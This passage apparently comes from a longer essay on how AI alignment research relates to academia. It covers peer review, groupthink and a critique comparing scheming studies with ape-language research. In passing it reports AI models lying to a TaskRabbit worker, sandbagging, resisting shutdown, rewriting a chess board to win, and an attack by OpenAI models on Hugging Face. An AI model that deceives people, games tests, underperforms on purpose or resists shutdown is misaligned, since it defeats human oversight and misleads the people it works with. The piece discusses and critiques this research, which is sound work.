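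PabloAMC defended leaving existential risk out, writing in *The role of academia in AI Safety* that the case for AI safety does not depend on it. When he first heard the argument from existential risk, he felt "Pascal mugged", meaning pressed to act on a small chance of an enormous loss. Skade also saw some use in recruiting people without mentioning existential risk, but mainly because one could convince them of it later. If the recruits found out about that plan, it could confirm the suspicion that Saphra described.

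Leaving the motivation for an experiment out of a paper doesn't make the experiment less sound. The agent in CoinRun ran past the coin regardless of what its trainers believed about extinction. But a student who learns about a problem only from a paper that omits the motivation may not know which parts of the problem matter most to the original concern, and may choose a follow-up project unrelated to that concern.

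Alignment researchers are less open about their views in papers because they are writing for sceptical outsiders. Being at a university matters less, since Hendrycks discussed existential risk openly on the forum while he was still a Berkeley student. Referees and chairs can make the problem worse by rejecting researchers who say what they think. It has probably eased since 2022, because ICLR eventually accepted Ngo's paper.

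### Results with too much authority

A conference paper's acceptance stays on record even if the author later has doubts. Adding a warning to a paper in the proceedings is harder than adding one to a forum post. Turner's forum post carries such a warning, which Thorstad's critique does not cite.

Research that never went through peer review has had the same problem. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) examined studies of scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. As far as they could tell, none of the main studies they discussed had yet passed formal peer review. Apollo Research, for example, had warned readers that a blog post about whether a model knows it is being tested was less rigorous than its published papers. Summerfield and colleagues called the post widely cited and noted that such warnings do not stop people from treating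 a result as firmer than it is.

They also described the story that GPT-4 tried to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep out bots, and falsely told him it was blind so that he would help. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model.

Blog posts and papers both gain too much authority when people cite their results without reading the caveats. Peer review can add to the problem by making a result look settled, but it also gives critics a fixed text to check, as with the 2022 proof on reward hacking.

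### The charge of groupthink

Critics of the forum argue that staying away from academia does more harm than joining it. The magazine Transformer described a field in which funders and researchers live and work in a few buildings in a few cities, so that members may mistake groupthink for truth. Hendrycks attributed the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers, and called it "misguided". Transformer disclosed that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, which ties the magazine to the same network.

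Summerfield and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, wrote that a small, overlapping group of authors had produced most of the papers on scheming. They added that these authors belong to a close community that expects very powerful AI soon, and that their sincere worry could lead them to read too much into what a model does.

Summerfield and colleagues compared this work with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and her trainers took this as evidence that she could combine words. Nobody had worked out how often such a pair would occur by chance. Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, later recorded every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. He found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it. Nim's longest sequence was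 16 signs, in which he begged for an orange. After Terrace published his results, funders stopped supporting the field.

Summerfield and colleagues found similar gaps in the research on scheming. In one study of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. This may show only that models follow instructions. In other studies, a model was told both to reach a goal at all costs and to shut down, and it sometimes resisted the shutdown. Summerfield's group pointed out that a model could waver in the same way between two desserts, which nobody would consider a threat to humanity.

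The critics accepted some of the evidence. In a study of chess, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which they agreed was hacking. But the study also counted unexpected moves as attempts to hack, and some of these could have been ordinary bad moves. The critics praised the field for releasing its data and code, and said they wanted better methods because they took the risks seriously. Their criticism also predates some of the most worrying incidents, including the July 2026 attack by OpenAI models on Hugging Face, which was a real company rather than a fictional target in a research scenario.

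The comparison with apes only partly supports the view that academia prevents groupthink. Terrace worked at a university, but so did other scientists who had shared the excitement, including a Harvard psychologist who compared the news to an SOS from outer space. Universities have also joined the rush into interpretability. In 2024, Saphra and a co-author listed students' need for advisors and funders' need for grant recipients among the reasons for its appeal.

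Some readers of the Transformer article replied that it was out of date. One claimed that most participants in the MATS training programme publish at a major conference, and that the rest work on subjects that do not interest academics. Another thought a fair comparison would show that academia is at least as insular. Neither gave figures. A reader who runs a safety programme agreed with the article and thought the field spends too little time checking its reasoning and assumptions.

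Dylan Hadfield-Menell has described how the forum's insularity looks to an academic. On Twitter he recalled an economist who posted a theoretical result about alignment on LessWrong. Commenters attacked the assumptions instead of asking what followed from them, and as far as Hadfield-Menell knows, the economist never worked on alignment again. He also complained that forum users treated assistance games as a failed solution, when he had meant them as a language for analysing alignment problems. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, answered that the site had more than 100 posts on assistance games and that Hadfield-Menell had never explained his view there. He added that Russell had publicly promoted them as something much closer to a solution.

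Both Ngo and Summerfield's team consider "scheming" too vague, but they recommend nearly opposite remedies. Ngo wants researchers to build better concepts without worrying about what the dominant field will accept. Summerfield and colleagues want clear hypotheses, control conditions, and counts of how often a behaviour occurs. A researcher can provide all three in a forum post, without a university job or a conference deadline.
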